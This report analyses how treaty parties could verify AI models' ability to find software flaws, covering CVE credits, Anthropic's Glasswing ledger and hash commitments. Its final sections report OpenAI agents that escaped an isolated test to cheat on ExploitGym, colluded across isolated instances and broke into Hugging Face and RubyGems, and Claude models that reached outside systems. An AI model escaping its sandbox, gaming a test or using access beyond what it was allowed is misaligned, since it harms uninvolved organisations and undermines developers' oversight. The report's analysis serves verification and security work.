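Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. It said the model had already found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Instead of releasing the model publicly, Anthropic gave access to partners so that they could find and fix flaws first. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation. In October, Anthropic merged the project into a system with three tiers of access (Todd, 2026, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

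Anthropic's Glasswing was probably the best-publicised search for vulnerabilities that any AI developer has run, yet by 9 November VulnCheck could trace only 442 of the year's 93,450 records to Anthropic, or about 0.5% (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). A Chinese or American developer could therefore begin finding flaws at the same rate without visibly changing the global count.

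Anthropic's real share is probably larger, because outsiders can measure only the open-source part of Glasswing. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and quietly fix do not appear in Anthropic's public list (Cornelißen 2026, *Glasswing*).

Figures for single companies reveal more, but they still do not show which model found the vulnerabilities. By mid-May, Google's Chrome browser had 563% more CVE disclosures than a year earlier. Google had confirmed that it was a Glasswing partner, and it also develops its own frontier models. Garrity suspects that Google used some combination of Mythos and its own models, but found no confirmation. If analysts cannot tell which of two American developers' models was responsible, a government would have more trouble identifying the model used in a rival state whose companies publish less.

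Washington could also miss a Chinese model's discoveries because of which organisations Epoch AI chose to count. About half of the 21 took part in Glasswing, so the count was well suited to detecting the effects of a model that Anthropic had given them. None of the 21 is Chinese. If a Chinese developer gave Huawei and Alibaba a similar model to secure their products, the count would miss the resulting records.

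### Records that credit an AI

Credits could remedy this, since they name whoever found the flaw. In April 2026 VulnCheck searched the whole catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and found 75 records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in other companies' integrations with them, and 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or outside collaborators. The credits varied considerably.

| Software and date of record | Credit | What the credit leaves open |
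|---|---|---|
| Firefox, 24 February (22 records) | Seven named people "using Claude from Anthropic" | Which Claude model they used and how much it did |
| NGINX Plus, 24 March | "Calif.io in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research" | How the outside firm, the model and Anthropic's staff divided the work |
| FreeBSD, 26 March | "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic" | Whether the model worked alone |
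| OpenSSL, 7 April | Two researchers from the firm Aisle, and "Alex Gaynor (Anthropic)" | Whether anyone used AI |
| wolfSSL, 9 April | "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" | Whether anyone used AI |

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw entirely on its own, but the record credits a person "using Claude", as the Firefox records do. Someone reading only the catalogue could not distinguish an autonomous discovery from one in which an expert asked a chatbot for help. Naveen Sunkavally, who found a flaw in the messaging software ActiveMQ, described the work as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human", but CVE records have no field for such an estimate.

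VulnCheck had to look well beyond the credit field to get from 40 records in April to 442 in November. It searched GitHub's advisories and changes to the Linux kernel, read advisories by hand, and used Anthropic's published list of findings. A rival state's intelligence service could do the same work, but it too would depend partly on what the developer chose to publish.

The broadest count of AI-attributed vulnerabilities had reached 1,061 by the end of June. Garrity (2026) compiled it for *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* by merging his list of Anthropic's discoveries with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks AI-assisted discoveries. He gives a separate figure for Anthropic's published findings but none for any Chinese developer.

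### Few of the credited flaws are exploited

Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities in the same half-year was 1.4%, so Garrity sees no sign that attackers favour flaws found by AI. With only 14 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 2.2%.

The two percentages also measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, including older flaws, divided by the number of records published in the same period. Zero Day Clock keeps those two counts separate because the number of records grew partly for administrative reasons.

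Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the available evidence. Exploitation is a useful measure for a company deciding what to patch, but it is weak evidence of whether a model has crossed a discovery threshold. Most of the credited finders are defenders who report flaws so that someone can fix them before an attack. Even a highly skilled model could have an exploitation rate of zero if its users promptly reported every flaw it found and everyone installed the fixes.

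Attacks on an AI-found flaw also do not show that the AI that found it was involved, because attackers can use the public record instead. A research agent from the company Hacktron AI autonomously found CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure and five more within a week. Google thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and published flaws, and considers this more likely than a wave of new zero-days.

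Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own programs on the victim's machine from a distance. Because such flaws are valuable to attackers, a high share of them among one developer's credited discoveries would be better evidence of serious offensive potential than a large number of minor bugs.

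### The CVE Program's pilot for AI companies

The CVE Program is testing a new role for frontier AI developers, which would let them issue identifiers for flaws that their models find in other people's software. Until now, a developer could be a CVE numbering authority without having this power. OpenAI (2025), for instance, became one for vulnerabilities that outsiders report in its own products. Callahan (2026), in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that Anthropic became a numbering authority on 28 July 2026.

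The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out the rules and runs for six months before a review. A developer must supply reproducible evidence for each flaw and have a human validate it. The developer may not assign an identifier if the software's maker is itself a numbering authority. Otherwise, the developer must offer the maker the choice of another authority, and may publish the record itself after 72 hours if no other authority has done so. Any flaw the developer discloses publicly should receive a record if it meets the programme's criteria, however minor the flaw.

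These records would help a treaty party mainly by naming the AI developer as the issuing authority, whatever the credit field contains. But the rule about software makers limits this benefit where it would matter most. Microsoft and Google, for example, issue their own identifiers, so an AI developer's discoveries in Windows or Chrome would still appear under the software maker's name. AI developers will mostly issue records for smaller suppliers and open-source projects, whose software has often had less testing.

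The pilot also adds no requirement to name the model that found a flaw or to describe how much a human helped. Both would be easy to add to a form, but the programme was built to help people patch servers, which they can do without knowing who or what found the flaw. Treaty negotiators who wanted this information would have to ask for it and then decide whether to believe the answers.

### What outsiders could check about HAWK

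In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reports that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. For example, halving the strength of a scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ steps to break reduces the work to 2⁶⁴ steps, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

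Rival states can check the attack itself without trusting Anthropic, because HAWK's design is public. A cryptographer in Beijing can follow the mathematics and try the method on a scaled-down version. HAWK's designers had good reason to look for a mistake in the attack. PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that they withdrew the scheme, which had survived two years of expert review, the day after Anthropic published.

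Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how the attack was found. The finished mathematics would look the same if a team of human cryptographers had worked it out over a year. An outsider would need Anthropic's logs to check the 60-hour figure or how the model and the researcher divided the work. Even someone with access to a similar model could not confirm the account by repeating the experiment later, because newer models may have been trained on the published solution.

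These details determine whether the discovery counts as crossing the threshold. Breaking HAWK in 60 hours would be strong evidence that a model had reached a threshold for expert-level discovery, but only checking a researcher's algebra would not. Human reviewers had failed to solve the problem for two years, so a rival state could infer that a purely human solution was less likely, but it could not rule one out.

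Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there was no vulnerable product for a CVE record to describe. A government that followed only CVE records could therefore have missed one of the year's most impressive discoveries.

### What Washington and Beijing could learn from each other's credits

By 6 April 2026, the day before the Glasswing announcement, the catalogue contained 30 records that VulnCheck later identified as crediting Anthropic or its collaborators. The 22 Firefox records had appeared six weeks before the announcement, and 21 of them scored at least 8.8 out of 10 for severity. If the credits were there from the start, Chinese analysts could have seen that an American company's AI was helping to find serious flaws in a heavily tested browser. The records did not show how independently the AI worked. Analysts could learn much more from Anthropic's announcement, and the records gave them grounds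 to believe it because Mozilla's engineers had accepted the flaws as real.

Washington could draw similar conclusions from Chinese credits. Suppose Mozilla credited 22 serious Firefox flaws to a team at a Chinese AI company "using" the company's own model. Mozilla's review would establish that the flaws were real, but Washington would still have to consider whether the team had used an American model, or had found the flaws by hand and credited its product as advertising. If the company had published the model's weights, American engineers could download the model and have it search the old version of Firefox, but they could not do this with an internal model.

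The catalogue credits some Chinese researchers, such as Chen Zhaojun for Log4Shell. But Washington could infer little about Chinese AI models' ability to find flaws from a shortage of credits to them, since a developer can report a flaw under an employee's name, report it through another company, or not report it at all.

A treaty would make the credits in vulnerability records less reliable. Developers now gain customers and prestige when the public believes their models find difficult flaws, so they have a reason to credit the model and perhaps exaggerate its part. If a credited discovery could halt a country's AI training, its developers would have a reason to leave the model out of the record.

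Suppose U.S. officials think there is a 50% chance that a Chinese developer has crossed the threshold, and that without a treaty 70% of developers that cross would advertise it through credited discoveries. If no credits appeared, the officials' estimate would fall to 23%. If a treaty required developers to halt once they received such credits, and only 10% of those that crossed would still claim them, the absence of credits would lower the estimate only to 47%. The 50%, 70% and 10% figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody claims credit falsely.

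Beijing would also object to using the catalogue as evidence, because an American government agency pays for it. The objection is weak for individual records, since anyone can install the old version of a program and reproduce the flaw. It is stronger for totals, which depend on the programme's decisions about who may issue identifiers and what qualifies for one.

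## Discoveries that never become public

The CVE catalogue contains only the flaws that somebody chose to report. To judge how many AI-discovered flaws it misses, an outsider needs to know how many a model found. Anthropic publishes that count for Project Glasswing.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that Mythos Preview had found an estimated 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late July, Garrity could trace 126 published CVE records to those findings, about 0.5% of the estimated total.

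That figure understates the share of real flaws that the catalogue held, because many of the 23,019 may not be flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls them candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, counted before anyone checked it. But even if nine in ten were false alarms, the catalogue would have held only 5 to 6% of the real flaws.

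Later counts are similar. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May totals to a public mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so outsiders can compare them with Anthropic's (2026) totals for 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Public identifiers | 88 patched flaws had one | 733 issued, of which 230 were CVE records |

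The 230 CVE records come to 0.6% of the November candidates. The other 503 identifiers are GitHub security advisories, and some flaws have both a CVE record and an advisory. VulnCheck's larger count of 442 records would give 1.2%, but it includes flaws from outside this programme.

### Where the findings stop

By November, Anthropic had not yet reported 87% of the candidates to a maintainer. It had reported another 12% that remained unpatched, and maintainers had patched fewer than 2%. Most of the gap therefore arises before anyone outside Anthropic and its contractors hears of a flaw.

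Outside security firms had reviewed 17% of the candidates and judged 94.2% of those to be real, so many candidates are unconfirmed. The rate probably doesn't hold for the rest, since Anthropic sends the most serious-looking candidates for review first. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix.

Software maintainers reject some of the flaws an AI developer reports and rate others as less serious. VulnCheck reports that the curl project rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, which can send findings without human review. The project confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had not yet assessed nine. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers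 rated 51.3% that way. A treaty party counting only serious flaws would have to discount the developer's figures accordingly.

Anthropic says it has a backlog because people cannot check and report flaws as fast as its models find them. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The backlog grew from about 21,400 unreported candidates in May to about 32,900 in November.

Once Anthropic reports a flaw, publication is under embargo. By convention, the finder waits up to 90 days for a fix before publishing. In May, Anthropic gave this wait as one of three reasons why maintainers had patched so few flaws. The others were that maintainers were overloaded and that Anthropic had probably undercounted the fixes, because some maintainers had fixed flaws without publishing an advisory.

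As the year went on, the embargo explained less of the delay in publishing flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) acknowledges that some serious flaws were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished in mid-November. From January 2027, the company will wait only 30 days before publishing high and critical flaws, and 45 days for others. Outsiders should then learn of reported flaws sooner, but the wait starts only when Anthropic sends a report, so the change does not affect candidate flaws still waiting to be checked.

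Missing records and credits explain little of the gap in open-source software, but almost all of it at Mozilla. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. According to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm, Detailed* (2026), the release produced 40 CVE records, three of which credited Anthropic. Mozilla had confirmed and fixed every flaw, so neither a backlog nor an embargo explains the gap there.

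Anthropic's totals also leave out the flaws in its partners' own products. By 22 May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 such flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders know a little about Microsoft's share only because of a leak. In a ProPublica story that Techdirt republished in August, reporters described an internal Microsoft slide showing that Mythos had found 90 "critical" and 141 "important" bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, in April alone.

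The security expert Bruce Schneier objects to having to take such figures on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he calls Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. A rival state could likewise check the 126 published records but not the 23,019 candidates.

### Flaws that governments keep

Anthropic plans to publish its findings eventually, but an intelligence agency may want to keep a flaw secret for as long as possible, because a fix would stop the agency from using it to break into a target's computers. The US National Security Agency, for example, used a Windows flaw in its EternalBlue exploit for years before warning Microsoft in 2017.

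The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose software flaws that the public does not know about. When an agency learns of one, officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of having it fixed against its value for espionage, law enforcement or military operations. They then either tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret and reconsider later.

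The only official public count covers one year. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in fiscal 2023. Officials had reviewed 29 of them for the first time and reconsidered the other ten from earlier years, so the government had evidently held at least ten flaws for some time before disclosing them. The appendix does not give the number the government still held, and the intelligence agencies do not track how many of the 39 were ever patched.

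Congress learns more than the public does. Zetter explains in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the intelligence committees receive a classified count of the flaws that agencies submitted for review and of those excluded through loopholes in the process. The law requires public appendices going back to 2018, but when Zetter wrote, the government had released only the one for 2023.

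*After the Flood* (Daniel, 2026) argues that the United States needs to change how it retains flaws for offensive use because AI will soon find many more of them. The existing process disclosed 39 flaws in a year and was not built for a model that produces thousands of candidate flaws.

China's government also collects flaws that private companies find. The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’* describes a 2021 rule under which businesses operating in China must report flaws to a government agency before they patch or publish them. The reports go to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They are due within 48 hours of discovery, according to SoS-VO's *The Emergence of Security Flaws as a 'National Resource' in China*. Binary Defense, a security company, notes that the rules forbid sharing a flaw with any foreign organisation except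 the product's maker.

The ministry has enforced its demand for early notice. It suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell, which the company had reported to the software's maintainers.

There is fairly good evidence that these reports reach Chinese intelligence, but less about how it uses them. Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* summarises an Atlantic Council study, which found that the rules give the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, access to flaws that earlier rules had not captured. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* quotes Microsoft's view that increased use of zero-days by China-based attackers "likely reflects" the first full year of the rules. The timing fits, but attackers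 might have used more zero-days that year anyway.

China's intelligence service was probably evaluating security flaws before 2021. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, studied 300 CVE records and concluded that the service had probably delayed the publication of several serious flaws in China's national vulnerability database. One Microsoft Office flaw appeared there 57 days later than in the American database, and a Chinese hacking group was exploiting it in the meantime. Recorded Future chose the 300 records partly because their delays were unusual, so the study can't be used to estimate how common such interference was.

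These rules make it harder to draw conclusions from Chinese credits. At least one foreign company told Atlantic Council researchers that it had seen a "significant decrease" in flaws reported from China. American companies might receive fewer Chinese reports even as Chinese AI models became much better at finding flaws, if the rules discouraged reporting abroad.

Beijing has a similar reason for suspicion. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse for sharing and patching flaws that AI finds (Hale, 2026, *White House launches 'Gold Eagle' cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Experts said the government was overselling it, though it could help organisations decide what to patch first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). The clearinghouse's declared purpose is defensive, but Chinese officials could not easily confirm that Washington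 keeps none of the flaws for itself.

### How a secret programme could leave no record

Finding a flaw requires no contact with the people who use the software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed at a vulnerability, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report with a working demonstration. Anthropic then asked another copy of the model whether the bug was real and interesting.

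A government laboratory could do all of this in secret. Open-source code is free to download, and the searches are cheap once the model exists. Anthropic's search found several dozen flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, including one that was 27 years old. The search took about a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000, and work on that scale would not be visible to satellites.

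An intelligence agency could use an internal model to find hundreds of serious flaws in Windows, tell nobody, and add nothing to the CVE catalogue. Outsiders would first learn of the programme from a leak or from a victim who noticed an attack using one of the flaws.

Other people may find the same flaws, which limits how long a secret stays useful. Anthropic reports that this is happening more often as models improve. Garrity found 18 published cases in which a maintainer had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when two of its own findings turn out to be the same bug, so VulnCheck seems to misread the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as a sign that others were finding the flaws first.

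Rediscovery would add a flaw to the catalogue without exposing the secret programme, because the record would list only the second finder. But it could give a rival's intelligence service a private clue. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) discusses how faster discovery could reduce governments' stocks of usable exploits. Suppose the United States secretly held 50 flaws in Chinese networking equipment and normally lost two a month to routine fixes. If 20 disappeared in one month, American analysts would have reason to suspect that someone had a much better way of finding them. They would not know whether it was a Chinese model, an American one or a large team of people. If China kept the flaws it found instead of fixing them, the analysts would see no unusual losses.

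### Why a disclosure trigger would reward silence

If a treaty halted training once CVE records credited a model with finding enough serious flaws, the model's developer would have a reason not to credit the model in those records. The flaws would still get fixed, and the developer would lose only the publicity for finding them.

The developer's government might prefer to keep the best flaws unreported so that its own hackers could use them. Training would continue, the state would gain weapons, and the software's users would remain exposed. The treaty would then make software less secure without changing the model's capability.

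A missing credit would be easy to pass off as normal practice. Only three records from Mozilla's 271 fixes credited Anthropic, even though Mozilla had no treaty to evade. A Chinese company could also cite its duty to report flaws to the ministry first. A rival that complained about missing credits would have to show that an AI had found the flaws, which is the fact it was trying to establish.

Negotiators could punish concealment instead of disclosure, for example by requiring developers to declare every serious flaw their models find, but states can punish only the concealment they detect. A safer design would exclude credited discoveries from the trigger and count them as a sign of good faith, so that developers still had a reason to report them.

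### Committing to a finding without revealing it

Developers have an honest reason for secrecy too, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A hash commitment lets a developer record that it has a finding without publishing the details. Sonatype compares it to a sealed envelope. Carlini and colleagues used one in April for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, a program that keeps customers on the same cloud server apart. They did not name the product, because its maker had not yet fixed the flaw. The method has five steps:

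1. The developer writes a document that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. It puts the document through a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.
3. It publishes only the string. The one for the virtual machine flaw begins "b63304b2". Nobody knows a practical way to work back from such a string to the document, or to write a different document that produces the same string.
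4. Once users have had time to install a fix, the developer publishes the document.
5. Anyone can put the document through the same formula. If the result matches the earlier string, the developer had that exact document when it published the string.

According to Sonatype, Anthropic published 14 such strings with the Mythos Preview announcement. It promised to reveal the document behind each one within 135 days of reporting the flaw. In May it opened a public ledger with 1,611 committed entries, about 7% of the candidates it had announced. Each string is computed from a file with a strict layout, because a stray space would produce a different string. The file identifies the project and the exact version of the code, gives the steps to reproduce the flaw, and includes a second hash that commits Anthropic to a specific demonstration attack.

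The ledger stayed at 1,611 entries through July, when Garrity counted more than 150 findings past their disclosure deadline. It then grew in batches, to 2,736 by early September and 7,349 by 2 November. VulnCheck describes all 7,349 as public, but an entry still under embargo can show little more than a string and a date.

### What a commitment can and cannot prove

A matching hash proves that the developer had the document by the time outsiders first saw the hash, but not by any earlier date the developer lists. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the day the hash appeared, or even the day the company computed it. If an entry with a June date first appeared in the batch that Garrity examined in September, it would prove possession only from the day of that batch. To confirm when an entry appeared, a rival state would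 need to save its own copies of the ledger or have a neutral body timestamp each entry.

The match also doesn't show who found the flaw, since human experts could have produced the same document, as with the attack on HAWK. The developer could seal the model's working logs along with the report. This would show that the logs existed by that date, but not that they were genuine or that no researcher had told the model where to look.

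A commitment also cannot show that the developer left nothing out. The ledger's 7,349 entries equal 19% of Anthropic's candidate count, and outsiders know about the difference only because Anthropic publishes both numbers. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity (2026) noticed in June that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview, though the dashboard listed it by November.

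Withdrawn entries leave another gap. Anthropic may withdraw an entry because the finding was wrong, someone already knew of the flaw, or an edit to the file produced a new hash. If it withdraws the entry before revealing the flaw, only the original hash and the date remain. VulnCheck counted 419 withdrawals by November. There is no sign that Anthropic used them to hide anything. Under a treaty, however, a state could use the same procedure to keep a valuable flaw secret, and its rival would have no document to check.

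A treaty could require each party to publish a cryptographically sealed record of every serious flaw its models found. If American investigators later caught a Chinese intrusion that used an unknown flaw, they could ask China to unseal any matching record. A match would prove that China had known of the flaw. If China produced none, it could say its hackers had found the flaw by hand, and the investigators would have to look for signs of AI in the intrusion itself.

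## Intrusions by AI agents and what their victims could tell

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing broke into the computers of outside organisations, which neither developer had intended. Both developers later published much of what their agents had done, so anyone can compare what the victims worked out for themselves with what the developers knew. The comparison gives some idea of how much a treaty party could work out after an attack by a rival's model.

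### What Hugging Face could see

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system ran the intrusion from start to finish. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys used to log in). The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

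Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and they helped to detect the intruder from a combination of several signals. The company then had AI agents read through more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. This took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. A government would also want to run a model on its own machines, since a query to a foreign provider could reveal what its investigators had found.

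Hugging Face was right that an AI had run the intrusion. It had seen many thousands of actions over a weekend, coming from many short-lived computing environments, and software that looked like a framework for security research. HiddenLayer, a security company, adds that the full reconstruction covered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and drew on both Hugging Face's own logs and logs that the agents had left on an outside machine they used as a base. A victim's logs record which commands ran. An agent's logs may also show the software deciding what to do next, which is much better evidence that no human was directing it, but a careful attacker would have deleted them.

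Hugging Face could not tell which model the intruder had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or a downloadable model without restrictions. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported a few days later that the company had still not publicly attributed the attack. Both suggestions were wrong, because the model that carried out most of the attack was an internal one that its developer was testing with safeguards switched off. An internal model is the most worrying possibility for a treaty party, and Hugging Face, despite its technical expertise, had not suggested it.

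### How OpenAI recognised its own models

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. They escaped the isolated test environment and searched for the answers.

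In August OpenAI published a technical report that explains how it found out. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI thought it might be a victim and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference.

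On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. It also told OpenAI that it had found the same outside account in its investigation, along with an OpenAI hostname (a machine's network name).

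The hostname would have been a useful but ambiguous lead for an outside investigator. It could have meant that OpenAI's models were attacking Hugging Face, or that someone had broken into OpenAI and was using its machines. The agents had also broken into OpenAI's own systems, so an investigator who found signs of that break-in could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI was another victim. OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the question by comparing stolen credentials, which required both companies to share what they had found.

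OpenAI also needed some luck, because the alert on 19 July came from agents attacking its own infrastructure, which according to the report contributed nothing to the Hugging Face break-in. Earlier warning signs had not led OpenAI to remove the danger. On 27 June, a tool warned that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and advised that it did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They repaired the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face.

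If a foreign government had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company could honestly have said it knew of no evidence that they had. A treaty that accepted a prompt denial as final would have closed the case three days too early. A better treaty would require developers to preserve their logs and search them before answering.

Two independent groups examined records from inside OpenAI. METR (2026) took no payment but accepted API credits and used roughly $400,000 worth. METR's review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, so the account of how OpenAI recognised its models rests mainly on the company's word, although Hugging Face could contradict the parts about its exchanges with OpenAI.

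### What only OpenAI's records showed

Hugging Face correctly described its intruder as a swarm but could not see its full size. Willison quotes METR's finding that roughly 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's experiments launched tens of thousands of agents in all. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that also examined the records, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The internal model was responsible for most of it.

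These figures help in deciding whether a model has reached an agreed level. The agents went from running their first code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also found previously unknown flaws. This comes close to the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that concerns novel attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI concludes that agents can successfully attack hardened production environments.

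A rival state could still dispute that the incident met the threshold. It could argue that a target is not hardened if users have left working credentials in public view, as some of Hugging Face's users had. It could also ask whether the wording refers to one agent or to 700 working together. The developers' texts mostly describe what "a model" can do, but a group of agents that share discoveries can succeed where each would fail alone. Negotiators would need to specify how many copies of a model may work together and for how long.

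The records also showed that the agents were trying to cheat on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. To the victim, the theft of private files and credentials looked like espionage or crime, and Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. If the victim had been a defence ministry and the model foreign, the ministry's government might have retaliated for a laboratory accident.

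### What outsiders traced back to May

Other OpenAI agents had left traces on the public internet two months earlier. On 11 May someone uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code for the programming language Ruby. The RubyGems security team announced a major attack the next day and paused new registrations. On 13 May *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) described more than 100 packages filled with data copied from the websites of British councils.

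Outsiders had therefore confirmed the event within two days, but nobody publicly named a developer for four months. On 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the packages to OpenAI's internal agents. They relied mainly on the packages, which anyone could download, but also spoke to RubyGems and a related documentation site. They had no access to the agents' reasoning and don't know whether an attempt to steal users' keys succeeded.

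Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, sets out three clues that pointed to OpenAI:

- Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or email address.
- The packages collected the same kinds of files, with similar tricks, as agents that had taken over disused wikis. OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.
- The code looked as if a language model had written it.

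Anyone can type "oai" into a form, including a rival who wants to frame OpenAI. Code written by a language model could come from any of dozens. Willison finds the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing clue. It is also the hardest to fake, at least for anyone who acted before the wiki case became public. But the comparison worked only because OpenAI had admitted to the wiki case. If a developer in a rival state admitted nothing, investigators might be able to show that two attacks came from the same source, but not whose model was behind them.

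Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, made a similar discovery in September. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reports his evidence that OpenAI agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and used them to send oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. He and other researchers thought the agents were looking for a way in, but found no evidence that the agents got in or that this activity was part of the July attack. A researcher at the security company SentinelOne said the behaviour matched that of OpenAI's known agents "to a tee".

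OpenAI responded that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May. Its technical report describes an agent that used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential that day to look for a missing file. The researchers said the probing appeared to go beyond that description. OpenAI has since privately notified Hugging Face of the activity that Wiedermann-Moeller found. In its response to Reuters, it did not offer another explanation for the odd files.

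Outsiders seem to have recognised OpenAI's agents in the RubyGems case before OpenAI did. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees realised their AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group to which Von Arx belongs, had worked it out. This is encouraging for a treaty party because it shows that a few researchers with public data can identify a developer that has not come forward. It also shows how long useful evidence can go unrecognised. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught the probing in May. Every intelligence service had access to the RubyGems packages at that time, but nobody yet had a confirmed OpenAI case to compare them with.

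### Break-ins by Claude that the victims missed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In three incidents, Claude models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had instructions to break into fictional targets and had been told that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given them access.

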